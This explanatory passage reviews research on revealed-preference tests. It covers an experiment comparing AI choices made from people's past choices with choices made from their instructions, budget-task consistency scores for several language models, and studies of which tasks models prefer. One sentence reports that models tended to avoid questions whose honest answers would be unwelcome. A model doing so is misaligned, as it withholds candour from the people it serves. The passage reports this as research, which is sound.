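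Results varied widely between people. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two AIs to choose for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but when the models had both sources of information and these pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%.

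The study measures agreement with what people chose, so it can't show which method would serve them better when their choices are mistakes. It also used similar lotteries in both parts. Instructions might have a larger advantage in situations unlike any the person has faced, where her past choices give little guidance.

### Language models as the buyers

Researchers also apply revealed-preference tests to AI systems. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four language models the kind of budget task that economists give to people. In each run, a model divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates. In the risk version, only one of the accounts would pay out. In the social version, one account belonged to someone else. Each model completed 100 runs of each version.

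The table shows their average scores on Afriat's efficiency index, which has a maximum of 1.

| | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Averages in comparable human experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

The two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, scored lower when all 25 questions came in a single prompt, and when they had to pick from a list of options instead of naming their own amounts. Telling a model to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation did not significantly change its consistency.

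In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes evaluating and training AI systems with tests of whether their choices are consistent, because these tests need no human labels and can run on unlimited artificial shopping problems. But he stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible objectives. For example, a model that always gave every point to the wrong account would pass.

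Andrews also suggests that the tests could be more demanding with more than the usual two goods and small number of budgets. Adding goods alone would make them less demanding, since Crawford and Tian found that random buyers pass more easily as the number of goods grows. The tests would also need more budgets, which is much easier to arrange with a language model than with a person.

The payoffs in these budget tasks are imaginary. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had each of 20 models do the tasks it chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. The models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

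In another experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Nearly all of the models most liked questions designed to show what they write when free to write anything. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to have circular ones, such as preferring question A to B, B to C, and C to A.

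These choices involve no prices or budget, so they don't give value ratios like the buyer's. The researchers instead estimated the strength of each preference from how consistently a model chose one type of question over another. A gap of 600 points on their scale means the model picks the preferred type about 97% of the time. As with the shopper who chose between bread and flour, this method measures preferences only relative to the randomness in the choices.
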